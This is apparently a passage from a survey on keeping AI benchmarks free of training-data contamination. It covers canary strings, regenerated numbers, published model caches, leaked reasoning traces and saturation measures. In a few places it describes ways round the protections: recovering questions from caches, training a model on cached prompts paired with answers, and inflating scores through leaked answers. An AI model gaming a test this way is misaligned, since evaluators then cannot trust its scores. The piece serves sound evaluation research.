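Answers can also leak into training data during grading. QuArch includes 1,124 free-response questions, and the model that judges the responses must have the correct answers. Prakash and colleagues therefore require judges whose providers don't train on the text they receive. A numeric benchmark doesn't need this precaution, because a local program can grade it.

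A canary string is a long random code that authors put in a benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. After training, researchers can give a model the first half of the code and see whether it produces the rest. Since nobody could guess the code, a correct completion shows that the model trained on text containing it.

Canary strings work only if developers filter their training data for them and anyone who copies a question copies the string too. If someone posts a question on a forum without the string, the filter won't catch the post. A model that can't complete the string may therefore still have seen the questions.

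Adding a canary takes almost no effort, but *Excess Separability* lists four widely used benchmarks without one, including MATH and MMLU. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence to show that these benchmarks have leaked.

### Changing the numbers

A benchmark can remain useful after its questions leak if a program can generate each question with new numbers and calculate the new answer. The ferry question shows that the authors have to choose those numbers carefully.

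If the ferry starts with 80 passengers instead of 48, 40 are aboard after the first island and 30 after the second. The answer is 30/80, which is still 3/8, so a model that had memorised the old answer would be marked correct. Starting with 50 passengers wouldn't work, because 6.25 passengers would have to get off at the second island.

The answer depends only on the shares that leave. If a share a of the passengers leaves at the first island and a share b of the rest at the second, the fraction still aboard is

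(1 − a)(1 − b)

If there are 60 passengers, with a = 1/3 and b = 2/5, then 40 are aboard after the first island. Then 16 leave, so 24 remain, and the answer is 24/60, or 2/5.

The number of different answers can also be small. A program that picks a and b from 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 can make 16 versions but only 10 different answers, because swapping a and b doesn't change the answer. A model could memorise all 10. Asking for the number of passengers instead of the fraction would allow many more answers.

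#### Three versions of each problem

The problems in UGMathBench come from a university's online homework system, which gives students different numbers to prevent cheating. Xu and colleagues published three versions of each problem. Their main measure, effective accuracy, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets all three versions right. The best of the 23 models they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 56.3%, about 12 points below its average accuracy on single versions.

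The researchers call this difference the "reasoning gap" and treat a gap of zero as a sign of true reasoning. But random slips also create a gap. A model that reasons correctly on every problem but slips 5% of the time would get all three versions right only 86% of the time (0.95³ = 0.857). The researchers also found that calculation errors were a major problem for o1-mini. The gap is therefore a reasonable measure of consistency but weak evidence of memorisation.

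The three published versions can leak into training data like any other questions, and their answers are public. Xu and colleagues plan to release more versions when the leading open models do too well on these three.

#### Comparing old numbers with new ones

In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared original problems with versions that had new numbers. Their benchmark, RV-Bench, uses 230 programs that each generated five questions. They based half of the programs on MATH and half on mathematical exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They set limits on the numbers by hand to keep the difficulty the same.

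The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 33 models.

| Model | MATH, original | MATH, new numbers | LeetCode, original | LeetCode, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 87.8 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4 | 46.4 | 33.0 | 27.1 |

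All 33 models did worse on problems with new numbers. Their scores on the MATH problems fell by 4.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary benchmarks are unreliable, partly because models may have seen the original problems in training.

The LeetCode results make contamination a less convincing explanation. The researchers had rewritten these programming exercises as mathematics questions because models were unlikely to have seen them in that form. If memory caused the drop on MATH, the drop on LeetCode should have been smaller. The average drop across the 33 models was about 10 points on both. The new versions may have been harder in a way the researchers did not detect, although they found no significant rise in calculation errors. Models may also have seen the LeetCode examples in their original form.

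Changing the numbers in a question stops a model from getting credit for an old answer. But developers can generate unlimited practice questions if the program that produces them is public. Keeping the program private and releasing new questions for each round of testing makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

### Publishing a model's internal state

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. When a model processes a question, it calculates lists of numbers called keys and values for every token and stores them in a cache, which saves processing the question again for each token of the answer. To begin answering, it needs only this cache and one more list, which describes the question's last token just before the model's final layer.

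The researchers would publish the cache and this list in place of the question, with the answer in plain text. A crawler that collected the ferry item would find "3/8" and a large file of numbers, but not the question's tokens, which ordinary training requires to connect the question to the answer.

A cache works only with the model that made it, so evaluators would have to translate it for every other model. One suggested method calculates the translation from the two models' weights. To support this, Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers joined parts of different models with little loss of performance. They call for tests of such methods on benchmarks.

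The proposal might not keep the questions secret. Other researchers have recovered the original text from caches, although their attack works much less well on the attention design that many current models use. Someone with the original model could also just add the instruction "Repeat the question" after the cache. This would probably work, because the cache has to preserve the question well enough for the model to answer it. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that authors could keep the original model private if they need stronger protection, but then evaluators couldn't use its weights to calculate a translation.

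A developer could also leave the cache unchanged and train the model to produce "3/8" after it. This doesn't require the text of the question, so the claim that nobody could learn from such a release seems too strong.

Storage is another difficulty. With Llama-2 7B, a fairly small model, a cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes. At that rate, the ferry question, which has about 55 tokens, would need about 28 megabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a compression method that keeps only 0.7% of the cache, which would reduce 50 gigabytes to 350 megabytes. That may work for a long document, but 0.7% of the ferry question is less than one token.

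Encoding the questions would also prevent outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The method works only for Transformer models, and it suits single questions better than conversations. The researchers suggest testing models on both the plain and encoded versions of existing benchmarks to see whether the scores agree.

### Model traces that repeat the question

Researchers can leak a restricted test by publishing their results. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had small models answer each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, at least 64 times. The project stored each prompt only as a hash, a short code that is calculated from the prompt but doesn't reveal its wording.

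Before releasing the data, Bahuguna split the questions into short sequences of words, hashed the sequences and searched the files for matches. The search found 5,669 across 198 files and 20,376 in the full collection of raw data.

The matches came from the model traces, because models often restate a question before they solve it. A trace for the ferry question might begin, "The ferry starts with 48 passengers, and half of them get off at the first island." One long restatement can produce many matches, so the 5,669 matches are not all separate leaks. The search may also have missed restatements that used different words.

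Bahuguna therefore released the data in two parts. Anyone can download the derived results, which contain no question text and are enough to reproduce every number in the paper. Researchers have to request the full traces, on the same terms as GPQA itself.

Published traces are a particular problem for benchmarks that leave out worked solutions. A trace that restates the ferry question, works through 24 and 18 and ends with 3/8 is a worked solution. If the researcher also publishes that it was marked correct, readers know that the answer is right. Anyone who posts graded traces from a strong model can replace most of the solutions the benchmark left out. This can easily happen when the questions are public, because nobody has a reason to check the traces for secrets before posting them.

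### The choices compared

| Choice | What is public | What it helps prevent | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Questions, answers and solutions | Nothing by itself | Everything | Authors have to keep writing new versions |
| No worked solutions | Questions and answers | Training on the authors' solutions | Answers, and solutions from other sources | Outsiders find it harder to check the key |
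| Private key | Questions | Training on the official answers | Answers that people or models work out | The keepers have to grade every submission |
| Randomised key | Questions and one of several correct answers | Readers learning the true answer from the key | The published key | Lower and noisier scores |
| Public sample and held-out set | The sample | Crawlers collecting the held-out questions | Source texts, and questions sent to providers | Outsiders can't check the ranking |
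| Fully private test | Examples and scores | Crawlers collecting any scored question | Source texts, and questions sent to providers | Outsiders can't rerun the test |
| Gated or encrypted files | Usually a description and a way to apply | Crawling and careless copying | Copies made by approved users | Authors have to manage access |
| Canary string | Whatever the authors choose, plus the code | Accidental training by developers who search for it | Copies without the code | Almost none |
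| New numbers | One or more versions of each question | Marks for memorised old answers | Published versions and the general method | Difficulty can change |
| Internal states | Caches and answers | Crawlers reading the questions | Text recovered from the caches | Storage, translation and lack of outside checks |

Authors can combine several of these restrictions. For example, they could publish most of the questions and answers with a canary string and hold back the rest, chosen at random. Leaving out the solutions prevents less than most of the other restrictions, but it takes less away from outsiders than hiding the questions.

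### Does secrecy keep a benchmark useful?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied why benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, which it calls saturation. It compared 56 benchmarks with public test data to four with private test data and found no meaningful difference in saturation.

Their measure uses the scores of the top five models. Let s₁ be the highest score, s₅ the fifth highest and n the number of questions. They first estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores:

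SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

The usual formula divides by n, but they use √n to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. The saturation index is then

exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An index near 1 means that the top models are practically tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

Akhtar and colleagues advise authors not to rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful. The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak because it includes only four private benchmarks. Each one shifts the group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between private and public benchmarks.

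Two equally saturated tests can also differ in contamination. Five models might score 95% on a private test because they have learned the subject, and five others might score 95% on a public test because they have memorised the answers. The index would be the same for both tests if they had the same number of questions.

A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose that on a test with 900 questions, the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 78%. Then SE is 0.105, R is 0.19 and the index is 0.96. If the best model had trained on leaked answers and scored 92% instead, R would be 1.55 and the index would drop to 0.09. The test would seem to separate the top models well, but only because the leak had widened the gap between their scores.

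The study found that a benchmark's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend on its own wasn't statistically significant. Older benchmarks have had more time to leak, but developers have also had more time to tune their models to them, and Akhtar and colleagues say they can't identify the cause. The link with size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, and so a lower index for the same gap in scores.

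Testing the same models on similar public and private questions gives more direct evidence of whether keeping questions private matters. In the GSM1k study, some models' scores on the public questions were inflated by up to 8% compared with their scores on the private ones, while the best models scored almost the same on both.
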